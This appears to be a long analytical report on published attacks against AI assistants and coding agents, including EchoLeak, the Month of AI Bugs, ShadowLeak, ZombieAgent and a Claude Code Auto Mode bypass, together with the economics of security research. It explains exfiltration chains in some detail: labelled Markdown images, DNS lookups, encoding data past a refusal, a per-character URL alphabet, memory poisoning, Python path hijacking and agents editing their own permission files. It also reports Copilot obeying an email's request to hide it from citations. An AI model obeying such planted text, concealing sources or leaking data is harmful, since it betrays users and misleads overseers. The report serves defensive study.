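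Microsoft calls both the link filter and the security policy "deterministic" defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The filter removed every ordinary link and the browser blocked every image from an unlisted domain, as their rules required, but the rules covered less than Microsoft needed them to. Microsoft had started blocking leaks through images after an earlier report from Johann Rehberger, and it says that it looks for variants of every flaw that outsiders report. The labelled image was evidently a variant that it had missed.

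The policy's list also includes Bing. SearchLeak, the Copilot chain that Varonis disclosed in June 2026, sent data out through Bing's image search, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*.

Another defence was that Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer, so an employee might have noticed an odd email among the sources. The email included a request that its reader not refer to it, and Copilot complied.

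### What the later case study reconstructed

Most of this account comes from Aim Labs, which had tested the product. *EchoLeak*, a later academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025) at George Washington University, is based only on public material. They did not reproduce the attack, and they acknowledge that some of their conclusions are inferences.

The sample emails in the paper were written for it, including a blunt one that it says the classifier would have flagged. Aim Labs published no record of its failed attempts. The paper also says that a victim would have seen only what looked like a broken image, and that the attacker's server would have logged a request from either Microsoft's servers or the victim's own address. Running the attack would have shown which, so this part of the account appears not to come from a test.

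The case study states some assumptions that Aim Labs left implicit. The email must get through ordinary spam filtering, which is plausible for a message with no attachment or malware, and the victim must use Copilot at least occasionally.

Reddy and Gujral also rate eight possible defences against each part of the attack. They expect four to stop the automatic leak: lists of permitted addresses, a stricter security policy, a proxy that loads only images with a valid signature, and human approval for external content. They rate the other four as failing, including separating trusted from untrusted text in the model's input and answering from internal sources by default. But elsewhere in the paper they write that separating the text could have blocked EchoLeak, and that the attack would fail if Copilot never used outside emails to answer internal questions. They call the ratings theoretical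 but also refer to "our tests", although they ran none, so the ratings are best read as suggestions to test. Aim's account supports the emphasis on network controls, since the security policy blocked the attack until the team found a way round it.

Both accounts present EchoLeak as a first. Reddy and Gujral describe earlier prompt injection attacks as largely theoretical, which is hard to reconcile with the working attacks on other products in Willison's list. Microsoft had itself described a very similar attack in a 2024 post about Spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text so that a model can tell it apart. In Microsoft's example, an email makes an assistant search a mailbox for sensitive messages and leak them through an image. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or severely limited which data could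 leak. On that reading, EchoLeak was new because it worked against a widely used product during ordinary use, with several defences running.

### Why feedback at each step matters

The team got a partial result at nearly every stage, so each time they could keep the parts that worked and replace the one that didn't. A link that survived in Copilot's answer gave them an attack that needed one click. When a labelled image survived too, they knew that only the browser's policy still blocked them. The SharePoint route needed the victim's cooperation, but it proved that a trusted Microsoft service could carry data to an outside server.

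Seeing whether each link works can save a tester a lot of effort. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a chain has five independent links, each with 20 options, only one of which works. If the tester can check each link separately, the search takes at most 100 attempts, and about 53 on average. If the tester sees only whether data arrives at the end, there are 20⁵ combinations, or 3.2 million, and the search takes about 1.6 million attempts on average.

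These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of the work behind EchoLeak, and real chains differ from the assumptions in several ways. Often more than one option works; Ravia, for example, lists several forms of labelled link and image that got past the filter. If four of the 20 options worked at every link in the chain, the average would fall to 21 attempts with feedback and about 3,100 without, a much smaller gap.

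The steps in the EchoLeak chain affected one another. The labelled notation got both links and images past the filter, so one discovery solved two problems. The email's wording, however, had to match the employee's question, look harmless to the classifier and still direct the model, so a change that helped with one could spoil another.

The example also assumes that the right option works every time, but a model may follow an instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next. If the right option at each link works half the time, the correct combination succeeds in only one attempt in 32, and a tester who sees only the final result will probably discard it. To have a 95% chance of recognising it, the tester would have to try each combination 95 times, for a total of about 304 million attempts. With feedback at each link, seven tries per option are enough, or 700 in total.

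The least realistic assumption is that the tester starts with a list of 20 options. Nobody gave Aim Labs a list that included the Teams function. The researchers' effort went into discovering that it existed, which the arithmetic doesn't count. Once they had found it, they could test whether it worked with a single request.

The researchers probably also got clearer feedback on some steps than on others. A researcher with a test account can read Copilot's answer to see whether a link has survived, and a browser's developer tools show which requests the content security policy has blocked. The early steps are harder to observe from outside. If a planted email has no effect on Copilot's answer, the classifier may have blocked it, the search may not have retrieved it, or the model may have received it without following its instructions. Telling these causes apart takes further experiments, such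 as asking Copilot a harmless question that only the email can answer.

### The skills the case needed

Much of the second half of the chain drew on web security skills. People who test websites are used to reading a Content Security Policy, working with obscure Markdown syntax and looking for a trusted server that will fetch an outside address, and they can do all of this without knowing how a language model works.

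To know where to apply those skills, the team had to learn what Copilot searches, what it removes from its answers, and which functions SharePoint and Teams offer. Learning this probably took much of the three months, and little of that knowledge would carry over to another vendor's assistant.

The researchers used their knowledge of model behaviour to get the email past the classifier and make Copilot retrieve and obey it. They also needed that knowledge to exploit the Teams function, because a web specialist who found only that function would have seen a server that fetches any address it receives, with no obvious way to put an employee's secrets into the address. The attack required web knowledge too, since someone who knew only how to write prompts would have been stuck when Copilot removed the link.

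Ravia has a background in both conventional vulnerability research and AI, and was a director of research in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. SearchLeak also drew on both fields, and Varonis (2026) describes it as one AI-specific weakness combined with two classic web bugs. Aim's researchers, who now work for Cato Networks, kept studying Copilot. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more zero-click chains that the team had found in it.

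## How researchers reuse a technique across products and after patches

The EchoLeak team's later attack chains suggest that much of what a researcher learns from one flaw can be reused. One person can therefore find many flaws by trying a known attack on other products with the same design or by returning to a product after its vendor has patched it.

### The Month of AI Bugs

Johann Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs, a series from August 2025, is the largest public example of one person trying the same attacks on many products. The count of disclosures above includes only the first half of the series. *Wrap Up*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, lists all 29 reports. Their titles name 15 products from 11 vendors, counting the code editor Windsurf and the coding agent Devin under one vendor because Devin's maker had agreed to buy Windsurf that July. Two reports, one on deep research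 agents and one on a demonstration "AI virus", are not tied to a single product.

The table groups the reports by main effect, based on their titles and Willison's summaries of the first 15. Some would fit in more than one row.

| Main effect | Reports | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Private data leaves the product | 12 | Amazon Q Developer, Amp, ChatGPT, Claude Code, Cline, Cursor, Devin, Google Jules, OpenHands, Windsurf (two), deep research agents |
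| An attacker runs commands or takes remote control | 8 | Amazon Q Developer, Amp, ChatGPT Codex, AWS Kiro, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Google Jules, OpenHands |
| The model reads instructions that people cannot see | 4 | Amazon Q Developer, Amp, Google Jules, Windsurf |
| The agent opens its own machine to the internet | 2 | Devin, Manus |
| Other | 3 | Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server, Windsurf's MCP integration, the AI virus |

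The first three rows contain 24 of the 29 reports. Amazon Q Developer, Amp and Jules each appear once in every one of these rows, so a researcher who had found these flaws in one product already had a list of things to try on the next.

The products often shared the mechanism as well as the effect. In both Amp and GitHub Copilot, the model could edit a settings file that controlled what the agent was allowed to do. A planted instruction could make the model change that file, and the agent could then run commands without the usual approval. In Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, Rehberger recalls finding that many coding agents could write to their configuration files.

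Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer both leaked data through DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. Claude Code asked the user to approve most commands but ran a few network diagnostic tools without asking. Those tools look up names, and a lookup reaches a server run by the name's owner, who can read a stolen password if the name includes one.

ChatGPT and ChatGPT Codex both relied on lists of trusted domains, and both lists included parts of Microsoft's cloud where anyone can rent space. An attacker could therefore set up a server at a trusted address. EchoLeak used the same principle, sending data out through a Microsoft service that the browser already trusted.

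Rehberger had used some of the attacks before. According to Willison, the one that made OpenHands install malware disguised as a support tool was the same attack Rehberger had used in October 2024 against Claude's computer-use feature, which lets the model operate a desktop. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a paper on how prompt injection has developed into multi-step attacks, cites his earlier work on Bing Chat, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek.

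### A chain that doubles as a test plan

Rehberger's conference paper *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) brings the findings together, presents his testing approach and names the recurring pattern the "AI Kill Chain", after a military term that security teams borrowed for the stages of an attack. In this pattern, prompt injection turns the model into a confused deputy, and the harness then runs a tool without waiting for a person to approve it.

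A tester can turn each stage into a question that applies to any new product, whatever its model or vendor. Where does the product read text that a stranger can write? What can it do with the user's permissions? Which of those actions run without approval? If all the dangerous actions require approval, the tester can look for a way to turn that requirement off, as the editable settings files allowed.

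The paper attributes the flaws to three design failures: vendors relied on the model's output as a security control, isolated the agents poorly, and left out human approval. A vendor that makes the same choices as its competitors will probably have the same flaws. In *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), Embrace The Red's announcement of the series, Rehberger wrote that every coding agent he reviewed had vulnerabilities.

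Academic teams have tested for shared causes more systematically. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes AIShellJack, a framework with 314 attack payloads covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers do after breaking into computers. In each test, the framework gave a coding assistant an ordinary task and a poisoned file of coding rules, then recorded which commands the assistant ran. The attacks worked across programming languages, tools and underlying models. The researchers took this as evidence of an architectural flaw rather than a bug in one application.

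Products can also share a flaw because they share a component. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports an attack that worked on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. When these agents read a discussion on GitHub, they use each comment's author and role to judge whom to trust. The attacker writes a comment that confuses the model about where one comment ends and the next begins, so the model can misread who wrote what. All three agents fetched the discussion through one of two tools made by GitHub, and the attack worked with both.

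### What it cost to test Devin

Rehberger spent $500 to test Devin for prompt injection, according to the title of one of his August reports. Researchers rarely publish their testing costs, so the figure is useful, but it's only one data point. If the $500 covered all three of his reports on Devin, each cost about $167, not counting his time.

His time was probably worth much more than the $500. He wrote that he had spent "many weekends and evenings" over several months on the series, and at an assumed $50 an hour, just ten hours of work would cost that much. The $500 also doesn't include the years he spent learning what to look for. In *Agentic ProbLLMs*, the slides for a December 2025 talk, Rehberger (2025) mentions that he has set up several offensive security teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses.

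Reusing a technique mainly spares researchers the work of discovering how an attack can work. The first person to leak data through a DNS lookup has to notice that a harmless diagnostic command can carry a secret. Someone testing the next product already knows this and can check which commands run without approval. But testers still have to learn each product's tools and settings, and a vendor may charge for access.

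### Going back after a repair

Radware, a Nasdaq-listed security company, found a second flaw in ChatGPT by getting around the fix for the first. Reusing a technique across products or after a patch is not limited to small firms, and a larger company can more easily keep staff working on one product after the first report.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT spends up to half an hour reading sources and writing a report. Like the hostile email described earlier, the attack hid instructions in a message sent to the user's connected Gmail account, but this time the agent itself opened the web address containing the stolen details.

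Unlike in EchoLeak, the vendor's own servers made the request, so no browser policy could stop it. Nothing appeared on the user's screen, and her employer's network tools couldn't see the data leave. Radware also saw no limits on which addresses the agent could open, whereas ChatGPT limited which domains it would display images from.

At first, the agent refused to send personal data, both when asked directly and when the email presented the transfer as the user's request. The researchers then noticed that the agent searched the web for a suspicious address instead of opening it, so they asked it what tools it had and learned of one that opened addresses directly. The agent also displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped them see why an attempt had failed.

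Later versions of the attack worked some of the time, though the agent might open the address without including the data. It would not send personal details in readable form. The researchers got around this restriction by having the model encode the details first, so that the software handling the request received only a string of characters. Radware reports that this succeeded every time in repeated tests, but does not say how many tests it ran.

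OpenAI responded to attacks of this type by allowing ChatGPT to open web addresses only exactly as it received them, even when told to add something. This blocked ShadowLeak, because the agent could no longer add the stolen details to the address.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Zvika Babo, one of the two lead researchers on ShadowLeak, got around the rule against changing web addresses. His email supplied a complete address for each letter and digit and for a space. The agent followed the rule by opening these addresses unchanged, but their order spelled out the secret, which the attacker's server recorded one character at a time. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports the same sequence of attack, repair and new attack.

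Babo reported ZombieAgent less than two months after OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak. He could keep the malicious email, the connected mailbox and the tool that opened web addresses, and had to replace only the step that OpenAI had blocked. In the earlier made-up chain of five links with 20 options each, a tester who knows which one link to replace needs at most 20 attempts instead of 100.

### Why fixed addresses still carried data

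A request can reveal information through the text of the address or through the agent's choice of that address over another. OpenAI's rule dealt only with the text. As long as private data could influence which of the attacker's addresses the agent opened, the attacker could infer the data from the requests.

An agent that chooses among *N* addresses can leak up to log₂ *N* bits with each request. Babo's alphabet had 37 characters (26 letters, ten digits and a space), so one request could carry about 5.2 bits, enough to identify one character, and an eight-character name took eight requests. Shortening the list slows the leak but doesn't stop it. With only two addresses, each request would still carry one bit, and the same name would take about 42 requests.

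A complete fix has to keep private data from affecting anything the attacker can observe. The vendor could stop an agent that has read private mail from opening any web address supplied by a stranger. It could also restrict the agent to destinations whose logs an attacker can't read.

According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, OpenAI's second fix stops ChatGPT from opening a link from an email unless the link appears in a well-known public index or the user typed it into the chat. This rule is stronger than the first because it excludes most addresses that an attacker could set up. It still depends on what the index contains, and the lists of trusted domains in ChatGPT and Codex had already failed because they included sites that anyone could rent.

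The same article attributes ZombieAgent to OpenAI's failure to stop the agent from adding a single letter to an address. In Radware's account, the email supplied every address in full, so the agent added nothing. If so, a ban on adding single letters would not have stopped the attack.

ZombieAgent also got around OpenAI's restrictions on ChatGPT's memory, which keeps information from one conversation to the next. An attacker who can write to that memory can make an attack permanent, so OpenAI had prevented ChatGPT from using it in a conversation where ChatGPT had already used a connected service such as Gmail. OpenAI had also prevented ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web address stored in memory. But Babo found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use Gmail afterwards. A shared file could add an instruction to memory to read a particular email before every answer, and that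 email contained the attacker's web addresses.

Both rules blocked the method of an earlier attack but allowed a close equivalent. Other researchers found their own ways past ChatGPT's defences that year. Rehberger's first report in August described an attack that used the list of domains from which ChatGPT would load images, and the flaws that Tenable published in November included a bypass of a safety feature.

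Researchers who follow up on a repair do not always find a new flaw, and failed attempts rarely become public, so these cases don't show how often the approach works. They do show that repeating the original attack is not enough for a vendor to confirm that a leak is closed, because a narrow repair will pass that test.

### Claude Code in August 2026

A year after the Month of AI Bugs, Rehberger returned to Claude Code. Anthropic had just made Auto Mode the default. This mode replaces most requests for human approval with a classifier that decides whether an action is safe. The change addressed the last stage of Rehberger's kill chain without restoring human approval.

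Anthropic had also commissioned an evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or two other Claude models in Auto Mode. Rehberger wanted to know whether that result would hold against an attack chain designed for the product.

In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), describes asking Claude Code to summarise a website he had prepared. The site blocked the agent's usual tool for reading pages, so the agent switched to a command-line program and downloaded an archive. The archive held encoded records and a program for decoding them. Claude declined to run the unfamiliar program, as Rehberger had expected, and wrote its own decoder.

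That decoder was harmless, but Claude ran it inside the downloaded folder. The decoder used Python, which looks for components in the current folder before its standard library. A file in the archive had the same name as a standard component, so Python loaded the attacker's file instead. The decoding worked normally while the attacker's code also ran.

The plain form of the older attack no longer worked. In 2024 Claude had downloaded and launched a stranger's program, but in 2026 it refused. The new attack still relied on the same general arrangement, in which an agent handles material from a stranger, acts with the user's permissions and runs commands without asking anyone. The trick with Python's search order was also already well known from ordinary software security. Rehberger applied it to an agent that could be led into writing the vulnerable command itself.

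The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* presents the case as another example of a model following what it reads. Willison (2026) at first treated it as prompt injection too, but he added a correction after a reader pointed out that Claude never followed a malicious instruction from the site. He now calls it a "confused environment attack". The correction is persuasive. It also means that a filter for planted commands would have found little in the web page, because the site only made one course of action more convenient than the others.

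In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious process and tried to stop it, but Auto Mode's classifier blocked the command. Rehberger recommends running such agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access, which limits the damage no matter how the attack begins.

According to *Исследователь обошел защиту Claude Code, попросив ИИ пересказать содержание сайта* (2026), a report in the Russian security magazine Хакер, the researcher tested three variants of the attack five times each, with success rates of 60 to 80%. Four successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 28% to over 99%, at the 95% confidence level. The results show that the attack can work, but the sample is too small to establish how reliable it is.

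The commissioned evaluation has a similar limit. It recorded no successes in 720 attempts, but these were ten runs each of 72 scenarios. Treating the scenarios as the sample puts the true success rate below about 4%, with 95% confidence, compared with about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent. Even the 4% bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same population as the scenarios. It doesn't cover Rehberger's attack, which he built for this product, changing tools, file formats and languages to reach a weakness he already knew.

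### What familiar patterns can miss

Rehberger's August reports describe similar flaws in several products, which is good evidence that the flaws come from shared design choices but weaker evidence about which flaws matter most. He chose the products and knew the patterns before he started, so the results partly reflect what he set out to find. A tester who always begins with image leaks, settings files and invisible text will find those problems wherever they exist, and may stop before finding a flaw that nobody has described.

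Overlap between researchers' findings is hard to interpret for the same reason. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals turn up in both, and the same method can estimate how many flaws remain in a product. If two researchers search independently and each find ten flaws, five of them the same, the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 5, or 20. Together they have found 15, so about five remain. But if both worked from the same list of known patterns, they would tend to find the same flaws, and the estimate would be too low. The three reports on Google's Antigravity within about a week could therefore mean that its worst flaws were easy to find, or that all the finders had looked in the same places.

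Rehberger's own list includes exceptions. The flaw in Anthropic's Filesystem server was a conventional programming error in how the software checked folder names, and the two reports about opening a machine to the internet depended on what the particular agents could do. A researcher who learns a product well can notice such problems while working through a familiar list. Testing with a fixed collection of old attacks is least likely to reveal them, because the collection has no entry for them until someone publishes the first case.

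## What pays for outside research

Researchers who test other companies' products do so for different rewards. An individual may receive a bounty, or build a reputation that leads to talks and jobs. A small firm can attract customers and investors, and its founders may eventually sell the company. Academics need publications. These rewards all favour some findings over others, so they influence which products outsiders test and what they publish.

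### What individuals earn

Google's records give a rough idea of what bounties pay. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) analysed the flaws that outsiders reported to Google's main bounty programme in 2023 and 2024. All six authors list Google as an affiliation, and they used company data that outsiders can't check. The average payment per flaw was $1,507 until Google raised its rewards in July 2024, and $4,175 in the six months afterwards. Multiplying those averages by the monthly flaw counts gives a total of about $2.2 million for 487 researchers, or roughly $4,500 each over two years.

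That figure leaves out grants and special events. It also leaves out everyone who looked and found nothing, since all 487 researchers had found at least one flaw. A few of them found many, so the typical researcher probably earned less than the average.

Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two types of participant. "Professional" researchers treat bug hunting as a major source of income, while "incidental" ones do it as a hobby or come across flaws while using Google's products. Wang and colleagues think most participants are incidental, but they inferred this from how many bugs each person found and had no data on their jobs or incomes.

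AI vendors have different reward rules, and a genuine finding may earn no money. Ayush Paul received public credit for his attack on Claude, but no bounty. Michael Bargury presented his Copilot attacks at a security conference, which also drew attention to a company he had co-founded, and Johann Rehberger turned his August reports into a talk and a conference paper. The value of such exposure in fees or job offers is harder to estimate, because employers seldom explain why they hired someone.

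A researcher can also sell a flaw to an exploit broker, who buys unpublished ways of attacking software. According to Wang and colleagues, brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programmes, but for a much narrower range of flaws. The vendor may never learn of a flaw sold this way.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

In July 2024, Google raised its rewards by up to about 200%, after hardly changing them since 2013. The maximum went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest-priority targets stayed the same. Wang and colleagues compared the number of bugs per month before and after the change.

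Their dataset runs from January 2023 to December 2024 and contains 957 distinct bugs from the 487 researchers. The monthly averages imply about 927 bugs, and the paper does not explain the difference. For comparison, they used 367 bugs from two other Google programmes that hadn't changed their reward rates, one for abuse of Google's products and one for its open-source software.

The monthly average rose by 12.94 bugs, or about 37%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 22.0. But the number could have risen for other reasons, so the researchers fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after it. They then measured the gap between the lines at the date the rewards increased. If the higher rewards had an immediate effect, the second line should begin above the end of the first.

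The estimated jump was about ten bugs a month, but the confidence interval ran from −8 to 28, so there may have been no jump at all. There was no clear change in the slope either. In another test, two lines fitted the data better than one, which suggests that something changed around then but not that the rewards caused it. Bugs can take months to find, so a slow response would be hard to detect in only six months of data.

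Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, with similar rewards, which complicates the comparison because the launch itself may have attracted researchers. Cloud bugs had made up roughly 40% of the total, and when Wang and colleagues removed them, the overall rise disappeared. They point out that a large grant in December drew top researchers away from the remaining programme, which may have hidden a real increase. The evidence that higher rewards led researchers to find more bugs overall is weak.

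The results for the most valuable bugs are stronger. The next table gives each type's elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 would mean that the number of bugs doubled when the average payment doubled.

| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Change in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
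|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | About 0.3 | About 3.3 | About +124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

"High merit" means Google's reviewers considered the report exceptional, and "Tier 0" covers targets where a flaw would have a global impact. The monthly and payment figures for Tier 0 are calculated from other numbers in the paper. Of the high-value types, only Tier 0 showed a statistically significant jump at the date of the change. Tier 0 and high-merit bugs still increased when the researchers left out cloud products, and the comparison programmes showed no similar rise.

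The elasticity of 7.24 is based on only about six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the change and about 20 in the six months after. Labelling may also account for some of the increase. Google's rewards table from before July 2024 has no Tier 0 column, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how reviewers assigned older bugs to that tier. The High merit estimate avoids this labelling problem, but its interval extends well below 1.

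Another problem affects all the elasticities. The average payment in the comparison programmes rose by 76% even though their reward rates stayed the same, so average payments can change a lot for other reasons, such as a different mix of bugs.

Google's monthly spending on these bounties rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. If the higher rewards caused the entire increase in bugs, each additional bug cost Google about $11,500. That may still be good value, since Google wanted more serious bugs rather than a larger total.

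People who had reported to the programme before accounted for much of the rise in high-value bugs. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive, and none of that group had moved from the comparison programmes. Wang and colleagues think the higher rewards may have drawn skilled researchers away from other companies' programmes, in which case part of Google's gain came at those companies' expense.

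These results may not carry over to AI products. The bugs were probably mostly conventional, since the rewards table lists website and server flaws such as SQL injection. The main data also end before AI tools for finding and reporting bugs spread in 2025, when poor AI-written reports began to overwhelm some reviewers. Google added AI products to its abuse programme that year, and they accounted for most of that programme's additional high-merit bugs. Researchers evidently looked at AI products once they were eligible, though new products may also have had flaws that were easier to find.

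### Publications and university spin-offs

Reviewers look for new methods, so testing one more application would have added little to the HouYi study, which covered 36. Researchers also get little academic credit for retesting a product after each update, unless the fix itself raises a new question.

Academic work can also become a company, as ETH Zurich researchers' work on AI agents did when Invariant Labs spun out of the university in 2024. By June 2025 the company had published its attack on GitHub's MCP server and had a buyer, the security company Snyk, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025).

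### Disclosure as marketing

A small security firm has to convince customers that a risk is real and that it understands the risk better than its competitors do. Publishing a flaw in a famous product helps with both, and the press coverage is free. Other security companies can also benefit. SiliconANGLE's article on EchoLeak quoted employees of two, Wallarm and SOCRadar. The SOCRadar executive said the flaw pointed to a wider problem that required "runtime guardrails", a type of product that many security firms sell.

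Naming a type of attack can bring attention for longer than finding a single flaw. Tech.eu's *Snyk acquires AI security pioneer Invariant Labs* (2025) credits Invariant with discovering and naming "tool poisoning", in which an attacker hides instructions in the description of a tool that a model reads. CRN's *Snyk Strengthens Its Hand Against Emerging AI Threats With Acquisition* reports that Snyk used this record to explain the purchase, praising the team's "industry-first intelligence" on attacks against agents. Converge Digest's *Cato Networks acquires Aim Security to secure enterprise AI* also mentions EchoLeak.

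Disclosures may also influence investors, but this is harder to establish. Zenity, which published attacks on several AI products, raised $125 million in August 2026. *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million Norwest-led round* (Gordon, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Ben Kliger, on the need to monitor what agents do rather than only the prompts they receive. Zenity's published attacks support that argument, but the article doesn't mention them. It gives the company's headcount as 230, so Zenity was probably also below the 250-employee line a year earlier, when it published its attack on Cursor.

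### Who bought the start-ups

Large companies bought several AI security start-ups in 2025 and 2026. The table lists six of them and shows whether each had published one of the 23 disclosures counted from Willison's list.

| Start-up | Buyer | Date | Price | Disclosure among the 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs | Snyk | June 2025 | Undisclosed | GitHub's MCP server, May 2025 |
| Aim Security | Cato Networks | September 2025 | Undisclosed, reportedly $350 million | EchoLeak, June 2025 |
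| Lakera | Check Point | Completed in late 2025 | About $190 million net cash | None |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced March 2026 | Undisclosed | None |
| LayerX | Akamai | Completed July 2026 | About $205 million | None |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | Announced November 2026 | Undisclosed, reportedly $95 million | None |

SiliconANGLE's *Cato Networks acquires Aim Security to expand AI security capabilities* (2025) gives the price of Aim. Cato Networks (2025) called the purchase its first acquisition. Akamai (2026) published the price of LayerX, whose product adds security controls to web browsers. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for the price of Dreadnode.

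Press estimates of these prices can be far off. CTech's headline was *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security*, but Check Point later reported paying about $190 million in net cash. The estimate may have been too high or included payments that the cash figure left out. The $350 million figure for Aim deserves the same caution.

Even less information is available about the sale of Promptfoo. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI’s Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* (2026) reports that the company had raised $23 million, and Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) cites a valuation of $119 million after its 2025 funding round, but neither figure is the sale price.

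Aim and Invariant both found buyers within about three months of their best-known disclosures, but the disclosures may not have caused the sales. Negotiations can take months, and the buyers also acquired products, staff and sometimes customers. The other four start-ups found buyers without a disclosure on the list, though they may have published flaws that Willison didn't tag. Promptfoo and Dreadnode sold testing tools, which were valuable whether or not the companies published attacks.

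The sums help explain why a start-up would let a team spend three months on one attack chain. If the reported price is right, Aim sold for the equivalent of 84,000 bounties at Google's later average. Publicity that made such a sale even slightly more likely could be worth more to the founders than any bounty from Microsoft.

### Independence after a sale

When a security company buys a start-up, the researchers can often keep testing the same AI products. After Cato Networks bought Aim, the former Aim team found three more attack chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Cato does not make. The team counted as a small firm in June 2025 but now works for a large company, so a count by firm size would show a decline in small-firm research even if nobody had stopped working. A new employer may discourage tests of a business partner's products, but there is no sign that this has happened at Cato.

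A security firm's position changes more when its buyer is an AI vendor. OpenAI (2026) plans to build Promptfoo's automated security tests into Frontier, its platform for business agents. Promptfoo's staff would then work for OpenAI whether they were testing its products or those of competitors such as Anthropic and Google. Much the same applies to Wiz, a cloud and AI security company that Google bought for $32 billion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Round-Up* (2026) says Google completed the deal in the same week.

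Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, promise that their tool will remain open source and keep supporting models from many providers. This matters to existing users because, as TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier* points out, the tool's value was never limited to OpenAI's models. Outsiders can check part of the promise by watching whether the tool keeps getting new tests for both OpenAI's products and its rivals'. If it doesn't, other developers can copy the open code and maintain their own version.

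Outside researchers can't see what Promptfoo's staff find inside OpenAI. The staff could have access to source code and logs that outsiders lack, and might find flaws sooner and get them fixed faster. That would benefit OpenAI's customers, but the public might never learn about the flaws.

### A test with a conclusion in mind

Commercial motives are unusually visible in a July 2026 report from Rein Security, a security company. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, Rein's researchers set out to show that "LLM gateways", which inspect the prompts entering a model and the replies leaving it, are insufficient for AI products that take actions. These gateways are a rival to the type of defence Rein recommends, which monitors what an agent does while it runs.

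The researchers tested a major retailer's shopping assistant through its public mobile app. Its product comparison feature retrieved outside web pages, which gave them a way to supply their own instructions. The main chat filtered requests unrelated to shopping, but the ordinary search field could also reach the assistant and was filtered less strictly. They used it to obtain parts of the assistant's hidden instructions and information about its tools. They say they then ran code in the assistant's backend environment. They also found Google Maps keys in the app's network traffic.

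Rein told the retailer about the flaws on 13 March 2026, the day after finding them. When Rein published the report 125 days later, it said the retailer had still not fixed them. Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons.

A reproducible proof is valid no matter why someone produced it, though this doesn't answer every concern about motive. Aim also had a product to sell, but EchoLeak worked and Microsoft fixed it. Independent researchers have motives as well, since anyone who announces a month of bugs needs enough bugs to fill the month.

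The reply is less helpful in Rein's case. Other researchers can't repeat the test without knowing which retailer was involved, and SecurityInfoWatch reports no confirmation from the retailer. Withholding the name may protect shoppers while the flaws are unfixed, but readers have to take Rein's word for the results, including the claim about running code.

Even a fully confirmed attack would show only that this retailer's defences failed, which is a narrower conclusion than Rein wanted. The search field was a way in because the retailer had applied its filter unevenly, and a gateway that covered every input might have blocked that route. Keys in an app's traffic have nothing to do with whether gateways work. Rein's best argument is the more general one that a gateway that inspects only prompts and replies misses the tool calls in between, which is also why endpoint scanners miss many leaks.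 But that limit follows from how gateways are designed and existed before anyone tested the retailer.

Researchers' motives matter most when they choose which tests to run and which results to publish. Suppose a firm tests 20 assistants protected by gateways and breaks into one. It could publish that attack with complete proof and not mention the 19 it failed to break into. There is no sign that Rein did this, but readers could not tell if it had.

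### What outsiders have little reason to test

Researchers earn almost nothing from failed attacks. Someone who spends three months on an assistant and finds no flaw collects no bounty and probably has no talk to give. Readers of the public record therefore can't tell a product that withstood a serious attempt from one that nobody tried to attack. The same is true of fixes, since a report that OpenAI's fix had held would have attracted much less interest than Radware's second attack on ChatGPT.

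Fame also affects which products researchers test. A flaw in ChatGPT or Copilot interests journalists, conference organisers and potential customers. A similar flaw in an assistant that a hospital or insurer built for itself interests few people outside that organisation, and testing it without permission may be illegal. Piao and colleagues found that many AI vendors have no reporting channel. Rein's report describes a rare public case involving a company's own assistant, but the public doesn't know which retailer it was.

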